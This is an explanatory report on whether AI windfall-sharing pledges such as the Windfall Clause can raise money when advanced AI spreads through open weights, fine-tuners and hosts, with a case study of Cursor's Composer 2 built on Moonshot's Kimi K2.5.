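# Who owes a share of AI wealth when advanced AI has no single owner

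## What a sharing pledge needs, and how advanced AI could spread without an owner

A sharing pledge is a promise to give away part of any very large gains from artificial intelligence (AI). Signatories make it before anyone knows who will profit most. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would bind a company that earned a windfall, meaning profits too large for any firm to earn without an economically transformative advance in AI. The aim is to spread wealth that might otherwise stay with a few developers and their shareholders. Such a pledge produces money only if some party holds the wealth, outsiders can identify that party, and it has signed.

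AI may not develop that way. Suppose that several leading companies sign a pledge in 2027 and that it falls due in 2035, after AI has transformed the economy, but the signatories report only ordinary profits. Advanced AI is running on thousands of machines in hospital server rooms, shipping firms and rented data centres across a dozen countries, and many of the operators use their own altered copy of a model that somebody published years before. Some of these operators have grown rich, but none of them promised to share anything. Whether any of them owes a share, and who could collect it, depends partly on how people make, copy and run AI models.

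### Weights, fine-tuning and hosting

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on an enormous body of text, compares its predictions with the text that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates about 6 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model released in January 2026, and, more speculatively, 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025.

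Arithmetic on that scale needs data centres full of specialized chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest training runs well above 100 megawatts, which is about what 80,000 households use. Few organizations can assemble such a site, and outsiders can easily detect the ones that do.

Once training ends, however, the weights are a file that costs very little to copy. A company can keep the model closed by holding the file on its own servers and selling access. Or it can publish the weights so that others can download, run and alter them, under terms that vary by licence. A model released this way is said to have open weights, which is a weaker condition than open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition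 of open source requires.

Publishing a model brings in new parties. A fine-tuner trains the model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to make its own version. A host runs the model on its own or rented computers and sells access, typically by the token, a small unit of text that is often part of a word. One host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026).

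Other users self-host, meaning they run the model on hardware they control, so no outside seller bills for the model's use. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), contains an example. To test GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It didn't use a paid service from Z.ai or any other host, so Z.ai had nothing to bill for.

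### Three routes to AI without a single owner

Published weights are the route that already exists. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview from a software-industry analyst firm, counts 51% of the 96 models it tracks as open in some fashion. The publisher of an open-weight model is usually a well-known company, but it can't tell from a download who goes on to run the model or what they earn from it.

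Hardware limits how far advanced AI can spread without an owner. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 2.8 terabytes even at one byte each, and RedMonk considers it impractical to run locally. Kryś and colleagues note that running open weights at scale takes specialized computers that typically sit in large clusters and cost more than most people can afford. Smaller models spread more easily. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. So the very best open models have many operators, most of whom can be found, while models about as capable as last year's best can run on a home computer.

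Nothing obliges companies to keep publishing their models, either. Training is expensive and giving a model away earns nothing directly, so companies publish for other reasons. NVIDIA does it to sell chips, and Alibaba does it to draw customers to its cloud business. These reasons can change. Meta built its reputation in the field on the open-weight Llama models, then released Muse Spark as a closed model. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in 2025 that he would not give away a model that had cost him billions, but on December 1, 2026, Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model.

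Decentralized training would also remove the single developer. It means training one model on many independent parties' computers, connected over the internet. The main obstacle is bandwidth, since the machines must keep exchanging updates to the weights. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model of 671 billion parameters with the simplest method over ordinary home connections would take 5,000 years. Newer methods let each machine work alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges but slightly reduce quality. Startups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research have trained working models this way, though with about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models. Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that such projects will reach the frontier this decade.

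These runs also have more of an owner than their name suggests. In most of them, one server combines the updates, or one organization assigns the work and monitors the machines. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralized training protocol, although some developers were aiming for one. The researchers warn that if developers succeed, there may be "no obvious point of accountability or intervention".

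Advanced AI may also not take the form of a single model. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to perform any task that humans routinely can, may first appear in a network of narrower AI agents that pass work to one another. They call this patchwork AGI, describe it as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity, and say people might not immediately recognize that it has arrived.

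This is the most speculative of the routes. Tomašev and colleagues describe a future network, and *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) still treats the idea as a hypothesis. Part of the case for it is also weaker now, because a network has less to add as single models become more capable. The 2025 paper notes that most models could not manage software tasks longer than about three hours, while Mozilla reports about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, at a 50% success rate. The economic half of the argument holds up better. For many jobs a cheap specialist system is good enough, so buyers have little reason to pay for the most capable one.

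### How far open models trail

A pledge among today's leading companies depends heavily on how long their models stay ahead of those anyone can download. The newest measurement, dated December 3, 2026, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It used an index that puts models from different years on a common scale, and identified when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score overall, 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the real gap could be wider.

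Other estimates of the lag range from about three to eight months. Epoch AI put the average at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In October 2026, it put the lag for cybersecurity at six to seven months. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind.

The choice of tests explains some of the spread. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI used its own unpublished software test, which involves rewriting programs in another programming language, and measured GLM-5.2 well below the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on that test and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. A comparison that relies on nearly solved tests will make the gap look small. On a set of contest mathematics problems, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

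It is unclear whether the gap is closing. On Epoch AI's general measure, it widened slightly between the two readings. In cybersecurity, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months.

By all these measurements, the strongest models come from well-known companies. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed a pledge, it would cover the frontier. But only some months after their models reached any given level of capability, people not bound by the pledge would have a comparable model.

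It is unclear whether a windfall could build up during so short a lead. RedMonk argues that buyers need only a model that is good enough, and that open-weight models reached that standard during 2026. Cloutier and colleagues describe the resulting fear that if open models stay close at a fraction of the price, models will become a commodity and the leading companies' margins will collapse. A pledge of profits would then have little to draw on. Yet they also put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion, so buyers have paid heavily for the lead so far. Measuring the lag in months can also mislead, because if models improve faster, systems three months apart will differ more.

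### Four questions, and why anyone would owe a share

Whether a pledge can produce money in a particular case comes down to four questions:

- Is there an identifiable party? Someone must be able to name the person or organization that built, altered, ran or profited from the system.
- Did that party promise? A pledge binds its signatories and nobody else.
- Does it hold the gains? A signatory may have built the system while the money went to users, hosts or chip makers.
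- Can anyone make it pay? A promise from a rich and well-known company is worth little if no court will enforce it.

The claim that AI without a single owner leaves "no obligated party" can refer to a failure at any of these points, and the remedy depends on which. For example, if the contributors to a training run appear only as addresses on a network, nobody can ask them to sign a pledge or take them to court. A government could require operators to register, or it could collect at a point that stays visible, such as the sale of chips or the rental of computers.

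A shipping firm that runs a published model on its own servers is easy to find and may have gained a great deal, but it never promised to share. It would help if more firms signed the pledge, but they would have to be willing to sign before they know whether they will profit. The model's publisher could also make payment a condition of the licence, so that the obligation applies to anyone who uses the weights. A tax would work without the firm's consent.

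Z.ai shows that a developer can be easy to identify and still hold little of the gain. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and gives Z.ai's revenue for 2025 as $105 million. That is a tiny fraction of Anthropic's revenue, even allowing for the different dates and for Z.ai's sales doubling each year. Had Z.ai pledged a share of its profits, the pledge would have captured very little of what its models are worth to the people who run them, and a stricter pledge would not change this. The money has to come from whoever received the gains, through a tax on profits or on use. Some of the gains are consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. A pledge of profits cannot capture that surplus, though users already have it.

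Even a signed pledge can be hard to enforce. A signatory might move its profits to a subsidiary that hasn't signed, or operate from a country whose courts ignore the pledge. A duty written into a licence has a further weakness because, as RedMonk notes, it is legally unsettled whether copyright applies to model weights. Tighter contracts might help with these problems, and so might having the company hand over money or shares before the gains arrive, but adding signatories would not.

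These are questions about collecting. Why a party should owe anything is a separate matter, and a duty-bearer, the person or organization that owes a duty, might owe a share on several grounds:

- Promise: it said that it would pay.
- Benefit received: it gained from a technology that others did much to create.
- Ability to pay: it has so much that giving some away costs it little.
- Law: a state with authority over it requires payment.

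Each ground for owing a share applies to different people. A promise binds only those who signed it. If people owe a share because they benefited, the shipping firm would owe one even though it signed nothing, and so would a small clinic that saves a little money with the same model. If they owe because they are able to pay, the clinic would be excused, but a landowner who grew rich from the AI boom without ever using a model would owe a share. A legislature can base a tax on either benefit or ability to pay and enforce it within its jurisdiction, even against people who reject that basis.

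## The Windfall Clause: a promise tied to one very profitable signatory

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a contract while a windfall still looks unlikely. Each company would agree to donate part of its profits if those profits ever grew to a large share of the world economy. The researchers offered this as a starting point for discussion and wrote that they were "not very confident" that companies ought to adopt it.

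*The Windfall Clause* defines a firm broadly, as any entity that builds or uses, or tries to build or use, AI systems capable of generating windfall profits, including nations, universities and groups of researchers. The shipping firm that runs a published model would count if it grew rich enough, but it would owe nothing unless it had signed the clause.

Most of the analysis concerns private corporations, because they lead AI development and because their directors' duties to shareholders raise awkward legal questions. The payment formula is also written for companies. O'Keefe and colleagues note that other kinds of signatory would need a unit other than profit, but they don't propose one.

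### How much a signatory would pay

Each year, the formula divides the signatory's profit by gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces that year. Profit means income before income tax, including the income of subsidiaries, whether or not it comes from AI. A designated body such as the World Bank would supply the figure for gross world product. The resulting ratio determines which brackets apply. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket.

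| Slice of profit, as a share of world product | Portion of the slice that the signatory donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues meant these numbers as an illustration. They associate a windfall with profits above 1% of world product and found no company in history that had earned that much. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world product, so Apple would have owed nothing. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only existing firm they placed above 0.1%.

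"The Windfall Clause" ties the brackets to gross world product because a fixed dollar amount could become modest if AI made the economy grow very quickly. The total owed rises smoothly with profit, so a signatory always keeps more by earning more. The 1% bracket would raise little money, but it would get companies used to paying before the sums became enormous. Early payments would also help show a court that the signatory meant to be bound.

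A worked example in the proposal shows why a company might agree to this. Suppose a signatory makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, a year in which the OECD forecasts a gross world product of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It would owe about $488 billion. A company that in 2019 saw a 1% chance of such profits, and discounted future costs at 10% a year, would have put the cost of the promise at about $650 million, even if it expected to keep paying $488 billion every year after 2060. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. In return, the company might win public goodwill, recruit researchers more easily and face less risk that a government would seize its assets.

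The promise has a low expected cost only while a windfall is unlikely. Once a company has a clear prospect of earning one, the expected cost rises and the company has less reason to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore regarded the project as urgent.

### Who would receive the money and enforce the promise

The other party to the contract would be a distributor, an organization that receives the donations and spends them or passes them on. It could be a fund whose expert managers pay for the most cost-effective projects to improve human welfare, or a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. A distributor also makes the promise easier to enforce, because no particular person would be responsible for suing over a promise made to humanity in general.

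O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts would treat the promise as binding. These courts enforce promises to charities more readily than other promises of gifts, and the distributor's case would be stronger if it had set up programmes because it expected the money. Shareholders might object that the directors had given away the company's profits. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a court would probably judge the decision by its expected cost at the time of signing. Shareholders would also have only about three years from the signing to challenge it, so they could not easily wait for the windfall and then cancel the promise.

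Enforcement could still fail. A company that earned several percent of world product would be among the most powerful organizations on Earth, with ample money for lawyers and lobbyists. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the signatory pay the distributor's legal fees, or giving the distributor part ownership of the company. They also suggest giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the signatory in court. They acknowledge that none of this would work if the rule of law broke down.

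### One firm or forty

Suppose that AI produces yearly profits equal to 3% of world product, and that a single signatory earns all of it. The signatory owes nothing on the first 0.1%, a hundredth of the next 0.9%, and a fifth of the remaining 2%:

(0 × 0.1%) + (0.01 × 0.9%) + (0.20 × 2%) = 0.409% of world product

This is 13.6% of the signatory's profit. If world product were $100 trillion, the firm would earn $3 trillion and donate $409 billion.

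If forty firms instead split the same profit equally, each would earn 0.075% of world product, or $75 billion, which falls entirely within the zero-rate bracket. All forty could sign the clause and comply with every term, and the distributor would still receive nothing.

| Number of equal firms | Profit of each, as a share of world product | Total donated if world product is $100 trillion | Share of profit donated |
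|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $409 billion | 13.6% |
| 2 | 1.5% | $218 billion | 7.3% |
| 3 | 1% | $27 billion | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.3% | $20 billion | 0.7% |
| 40 | 0.075% | $0 | 0% |

Donations would fall by more than half well before profits were split among forty firms. Three firms with equal profits would together donate less than a tenth of what one firm with the same total profit would. In October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had models of nearly equal capability, so if profits followed capability, the clause might raise little even if no profits went to smaller operators.

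This happens because the rates rise with profit and each firm starts at the bottom of the schedule, so dividing the same total profit among more firms puts more of it in the low brackets. Firms with equal profits owe nothing once their number reaches the total profit share divided by the threshold, which here is 3% divided by 0.1%, or thirty firms.

The clause is tied to one very profitable signatory partly because O'Keefe and colleagues designed it for a world in which a few firms capture most of the gains. They supported other measures for other outcomes. If forty firms shared the profit, none would have the power of a lone winner. But the researchers also wanted to help people who lose their jobs to AI, and the number of those people depends mainly on how much work AI takes over. People who lost their jobs would need help just as much if forty firms split the profit, and the firms' owners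 might still be a small and very rich group.

Forty competitors would probably also earn less in total than a monopolist, because competition would lower prices and pass part of the gain to customers, who would owe nothing under the clause.

### Lowering the threshold and counting affiliates

A lower threshold would bring the forty firms back under the clause. If the 20% rate began at profits of 0.05% of world product, each firm would owe 20% of its profits above that line, which equal 0.025% of world product. Together they would donate $200 billion, or 6.7% of their profits.

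But Apple crossed that line in 2018 without any windfall from AI. A company of that size would know when it signed that it was likely to pay. This would weaken O'Keefe and colleagues' legal argument, which depends on a low expected cost at signing. Sixty equal firms would also still owe nothing.

Splitting profit among firms leaves the total owed unchanged only if the same rate applies to every dollar. One precedent for a flat rate is the informal "5 percent club" of the 1960s and 1970s, whose members, all leading American firms, gave that share of their pre-tax earnings to charity. If all forty firms in the example did the same, they would donate $150 billion. But they would have to pay from the start, whether or not AI transformed the economy, and a rival that stayed out would keep all its profit.

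A signatory might divide its business among forty subsidiaries, each with profits below the threshold. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and add up the whole group's profits, which restores the $409 billion in the example. This would not combine the profits of forty firms with different owners.

Partial ownership is harder to classify. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company in October 2025. If Microsoft signed a clause that counted only majority-owned subsidiaries, OpenAI's profits would not count toward Microsoft's.

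### Binding buyers and licensees

A signatory could also try to sell its AI to a company that had not signed, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that it would have no reason to. The sale price would count as profit, so the signatory would owe a share of it, and its shareholders would lose unless the buyer paid at least what the AI was worth without the clause.

That argument works best when both sides know what the AI will earn, which they don't in an early sale. Suppose a system has a one-in-fifty chance of earning 3% of world product in some future year, and otherwise earns nothing. If world product is $100 trillion, the system's expected profit is $60 billion. If a buyer paid that amount and the seller's other profits were small, the seller would owe nothing. If the seller kept the system, it would have a one-in-fifty chance of owing $409 billion, an expected cost of about $8 billion. Both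 companies could therefore gain from a sale that removed the system from the clause.

English law might do little to prevent this. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student examined what a distributor could win in court after such a breach. The usual remedy is damages, money to make up for the injured party's loss. English courts ignore losses that depend on "remote speculation", and a judge might treat a windfall as too speculative until shortly before it happened. A court can instead order the signatory to carry out its promise, but not if that would force the signatory to break a contract with a good-faith buyer. The signatory might therefore keep the sale price and pay only modest damages.

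The student calls this an efficient breach. A company that honors the contract is certain to pay the full amount, while one that breaks it only might have to pay that much, plus legal fees. At most plausible odds, breaking the contract costs less.

Better drafting would help. The parties could agree that a panel of experts will value any loss, although the company would have an incentive to nominate AI sceptics. They could also state in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation, but the student thinks an English court would probably strike that out as a penalty. A promise of shares looks stronger than a promise of cash because courts treat some shares as unique and are more willing to order their delivery.

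In *England & Wales & Windfalls*, the same student recommends explicit bans on particular kinds of avoidance. For example, a signatory might have to give the distributor a day's notice before transferring its AI to another company in exchange for shares. The distributor could then ask a court to stop the transfer. A general duty to act in good faith would be less reliable, since English courts have often read such duties narrowly. The student stopped work on the project in 2023 and urged companies to consider using another country's law.

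The contract could also forbid a signatory from selling or licensing its AI to anyone who refused to sign. This can work when there is one buyer. When a company publishes its weights, there is no sale price to count, and the company doesn't know who would have to sign. The company could write the duty to share profits into the public licence, as Moonshot has done with a duty to pay for Kimi K3. But if each licensee applied the clause's brackets to its own profits, forty licensees each earning 0.075% of world product would still owe nothing.

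### Pooling the profits of an industry

A pooled threshold would address the arithmetic problem. The forty firms would add up their profits, apply the brackets to the total and divide the bill in proportion to what each had earned. They would again owe $409 billion on a combined profit of 3% of world product, or about $10.2 billion each.

This depends on nearly everyone joining. If only ten of the forty signed, their combined profit would be 0.75% of world product, and together they would owe only $6.5 billion. If the contract also counted non-signatories' profits when setting the rate, the ten would still pay 13.6%, or about $102 billion. Their thirty rivals would pay nothing, so each of the ten would have done better by not signing.

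A contract that takes effect only when every competitor has signed would reduce that risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies this arrangement in a mathematical model of a race to build transformative AI. Each firm chooses how much to spend on safety, which slows it down, and the fastest firm wins the prize. If the winner has to give part of the prize to good causes, losing matters less and firms have less reason to skimp on safety. The researchers found many cases in which all the firms would be better off with a clause, especially when the race was dangerous.

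The result is hard to apply to AI without a single owner. The model has a fixed set of competitors and one winner. In an industry of hosts, fine-tuners and firms that run models for themselves, new operators can appear at any time, and some may be impossible to identify. If one operator refused to join, all the others would be released from their promise. Even with a full list of members, the distributor would need to know the profits of private companies that may not publish accounts.

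Competition law is another obstacle. British law prohibits coordinated conduct that distorts trade, and the regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The law student thought the ordinary Windfall Clause was unlikely to break this law, but still advised signatories not to encourage their rivals to sign. A pooled clause requires them to do so. It also makes each firm's payment depend on its rivals' profits, which probably increases the legal risk.

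### Pledges that depend on a company's shares

The largest current commitment avoids part of the enforcement problem because a charity already owns the shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation received a 26% stake in the for-profit OpenAI Group, then worth about $130 billion, when OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares at a set price, which gives it significant additional equity if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

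EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 at $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in a warrant, which gives it rights to more shares. The Foundation doesn't have to wait for OpenAI's profits to reach a percentage of world economic output, or sue for a donation after a windfall. It also appoints OpenAI Group's directors. The warrant is more like the upper brackets of the Windfall Clause, since it becomes valuable only if one company is extraordinarily successful.

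OpenAI's earlier structure shared extreme gains differently. O'Keefe and colleagues write that the first investors could earn at most a hundred times what they had put in. OpenAI says that under the new structure, all shareholders own ordinary shares that rise in value together. The Foundation's portion of very large gains now depends on its stake and the warrant.

Ownership also doesn't determine how much the Foundation gives away. It made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or roughly 0.02% of the value of its holdings at the end of that year. It had held the new shares for only about two months by then, and its giving has since grown. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), the Foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the most recent eight months of 2026 and had paid out several hundred million of that. The Windfall Clause would instead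 fix in advance how much the company had to give away, although the distributor would still decide how to spend it.

Anthropic's founders have made their own giving pledges. They made these promises as individuals, but the amount given will depend on the value of Anthropic's shares. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a similar precedent, Founders Pledge, which binds technology entrepreneurs to give a percentage of their proceeds to charity when they sell their shares.

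Such commitments can become very valuable if the named company prospers. *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (The Business Times, June 2026) reported that OpenAI was aiming for a stock market valuation of up to $1 trillion. At that valuation, a 26% stake would be worth $260 billion. Taylor, writing as chair of OpenAI's board, said in *Built to benefit everyone* that the more OpenAI succeeds, the more its non-profit's stake is worth.

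If customers moved to cheap open models and OpenAI lost half its value, the Foundation's $140 billion in shares would shrink to $70 billion. AI might still create as much wealth as before, but the Foundation would have no claim on the hosts, fine-tuners and users who received it.

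## Composer 2: a product built on another company's open weights

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI that writes and corrects software. On March 19, 2026, it launched its own coding model, Composer 2, at a tenth of the list price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People soon learned that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Enough is known about the companies to trace where the money went and tell which of them a sharing pledge would have covered.

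### How the base model came to light

Cursor's launch post called Composer 2 "frontier-level" and, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), attributed its improvement to extra training by Cursor. The post didn't mention Kimi. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer known as Fynn found the connection within hours by sending the editor's traffic through a program that records messages and seeing a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and quickly did so again. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery, but VentureBeat's account is more detailed.

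Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, confirmed the connection and said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base next time. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said, in a statement reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the host Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

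Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and describes the later training. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after testing candidate models on coding knowledge and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code. It trained the model further on text that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks and the training process adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 44.2 for its predecessor, 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

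### The duty to display Kimi's name

Moonshot's licence lets companies use Kimi K2.5 commercially, with one condition for large products. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 on its user interface. The forum users Tepix and dheera quoted this condition when the model came out. It also covers products that use altered versions of the model, such as Composer 2. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, traces the condition to Kimi K2's July 2025 licence.

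Cursor was well above the revenue threshold. The newsletter Natural 20 put its annualized revenue at a reported $2 billion at the time of the launch, which is about $167 million a month, more than eight times the threshold. 鲍's Chinese business report *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路* supports that figure. It puts Anthropic's Claude Code at $2.5 billion in February 2026, about $500 million more than Cursor.

VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may not have complied with the display condition at first. But Moonshot said it had authorized the use, and a separate agreement may have replaced the public licence. Moonshot's statement included neither the terms nor a price.

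The condition requires only publicity, while Moonshot's later licence for Kimi K3 requires payment. Both requirements are hard to enforce against a company that downloads the weights and hides where its model came from.

### What each company's pledge would have covered

Moonshot made the base model, Fireworks supplied computing for reinforcement learning and for running the model, and Cursor trained the model further and sold it. Customers used it to write software.

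| Party | What it gained | What its own pledge of profits would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Any fee from the partnership, and publicity | Profit on that fee |
| Fireworks | Cursor's payments for computing | Profit on that work |
| Cursor | Customers' payments | Profit after paying its suppliers and other costs |
| Customers | Cheaper programming | Any resulting increase in their own profits |

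The three suppliers would almost certainly have owed nothing under the Windfall Clause. With world product at $100 trillion, the clause's threshold is fifty times Cursor's revenue. A flat pledge of 5% of profits would have no threshold, but it would still cover only the signatory's own profits.

If Moonshot had signed such a pledge, it would have owed 5% of whatever it earned from the partnership. Cursor could also have downloaded the weights and trained them without Fireworks. The public licence required no fee, so Moonshot might then have earned nothing from Composer 2, however well the product sold.

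Cursor collected the customers' money, which makes a pledge from it look more promising, but a pledge of profits might have raised nothing despite the company's $2 billion in revenue. 鲍 reports that Cursor's gross margin had been persistently negative, meaning that the service cost more to provide than customers paid for it. The Decoder reports that consumer subscriptions lost money while business contracts supported the company.

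Cursor's owners still did very well. In June 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, for $60 billion in SpaceX shares (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). Cursor (2026) announced in August that the purchase was complete. The SpaceX shares go to Anysphere's shareholders and don't count as company profit, so a pledge of company profits wouldn't cover them. If every shareholder had instead pledged 5% of their proceeds, as Founders Pledge members pledge a percentage of theirs, the total would be $3 billion once they sold their SpaceX shares for the full $60 billion.

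If Cursor signed a pledge but SpaceX didn't, SpaceX could now avoid it by recording the profits elsewhere in the group. Moonshot may drop out of the chain, since *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor is training new models from scratch.

Customers may have gained even while Cursor lost money. Composer 2's standard version costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. A job with ten million input tokens and one million output tokens would cost $7.50, compared with $75 for Claude Opus 4.6 at list price. A customer who would have paid $75 for equally good work gains $67.50 in consumer surplus. With the faster version, which is the default, the same job costs $22.50 and the surplus is $52.50. Cursor reportedly had more than a million daily users, so the total surplus could be large.

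If Moonshot, Fireworks and Cursor all signed it, a pledge of profits would at least avoid double counting, because a fee that Cursor pays to Fireworks reduces Cursor's profit and adds to Fireworks' income. A pledge of revenue would count the same money when a customer paid Cursor, again when Cursor paid Fireworks, and again if Fireworks paid Moonshot.

### Whether a quarter of the compute is a quarter of the value

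Robinson's figure compares how much computation each company paid for, which can differ greatly from how much each contributed, so it doesn't show that Moonshot deserves credit for a quarter of Composer 2's value. Compute is still a convenient basis for dividing credit because developers can estimate it without agreeing on whose ideas mattered most.

A fine-tuner can reduce the base developer's share by using more compute, even if the extra training achieves little. In May 2026, Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on the same Kimi base, and said more than 85% of the work was its own. If that refers to compute, Moonshot's share fell from about 25% to less than 15% in two months, although the weights were as useful to Cursor as before.

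Early training may also improve a model more per operation than later training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that the model's prediction error on Cursor's own code fell log-linearly during the additional training on code, so each further reduction of the same size took several times as much compute as the last. This suggests that the base contributed more than a quarter of the model's ability. But customers may care most about the last improvements, if those make a model good enough to replace Claude.

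The contributions are also hard to separate because each stage of training affects the next. Cursor tested this on a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family. It gave three copies different amounts of extra training on code, then put each through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better after the extra training also performed better after the reinforcement learning. Better starting weights probably made Cursor's own training on Kimi more effective too, so some of the benefit from Cursor's three quarters of the compute depended on Moonshot's quarter.

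The credit Moonshot deserves also depends on what Cursor would have done without Kimi K2.5. Suppose Composer 2 earned $100 million in profit, and Cursor would have earned $90 million with the next-best open model and nothing without any open model. Dividing the profit by share of compute would give Moonshot $25 million. But Cursor would have lost only $10 million if Kimi K2.5 alone had been unavailable, and the full $100 million if no company had published a suitable model. VentureBeat argues that few Western open models were suitable at the time, but Cursor could also have looked at Chinese models from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

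A count of training compute leaves out Cursor's other contributions, including its editor, its customers and its knowledge of how programmers work. Cursor also sells access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It had reached about $2 billion in annualized revenue by February, before Composer 2 launched, so crediting Moonshot with a quarter of that sum would be wrong.

The people offering estimates have interests of their own. Cursor wants customers to see it as a serious AI developer. Fireworks AI says most of the gains came from training done after the base model, and it sells computing for that training.

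If Moonshot and Cursor had both signed the same flat pledge, the way the value was divided between them would change how much each paid but not the total. If only Moonshot had signed, under a pledge based on compute it would owe a payment on $25 million that Cursor had received. A pledge based on each company's actual profits avoids this problem. Cursor may still morally owe something because it benefited from weights that Moonshot made, but its share of the compute doesn't determine how much.

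### The European test for a modified model

European law uses compute to determine when a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the party that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when a company that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of the altered version.

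The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale dangers particular to the most advanced models. The main indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

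By its own figure, Cursor is far above this threshold. If the base took one unit of compute and made up a quarter of the total, Cursor added three units. The threshold is a third of a unit, so Cursor used nine times that amount. A modifier stays within the threshold only if the base accounts for at least three quarters of the final total.

The result doesn't depend much on what Robinson meant by compute. For ordinary models, the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to changing the weights. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute to generate attempts at each task, and how much of this counts is debatable. But Cursor would pass the threshold if just over a ninth of its compute counted. The Decoder describes the quarter as a share of pretraining instead of all compute. On that reading, Cursor's reinforcement learning would be additional to its share of pretraining,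 making its total contribution even larger.

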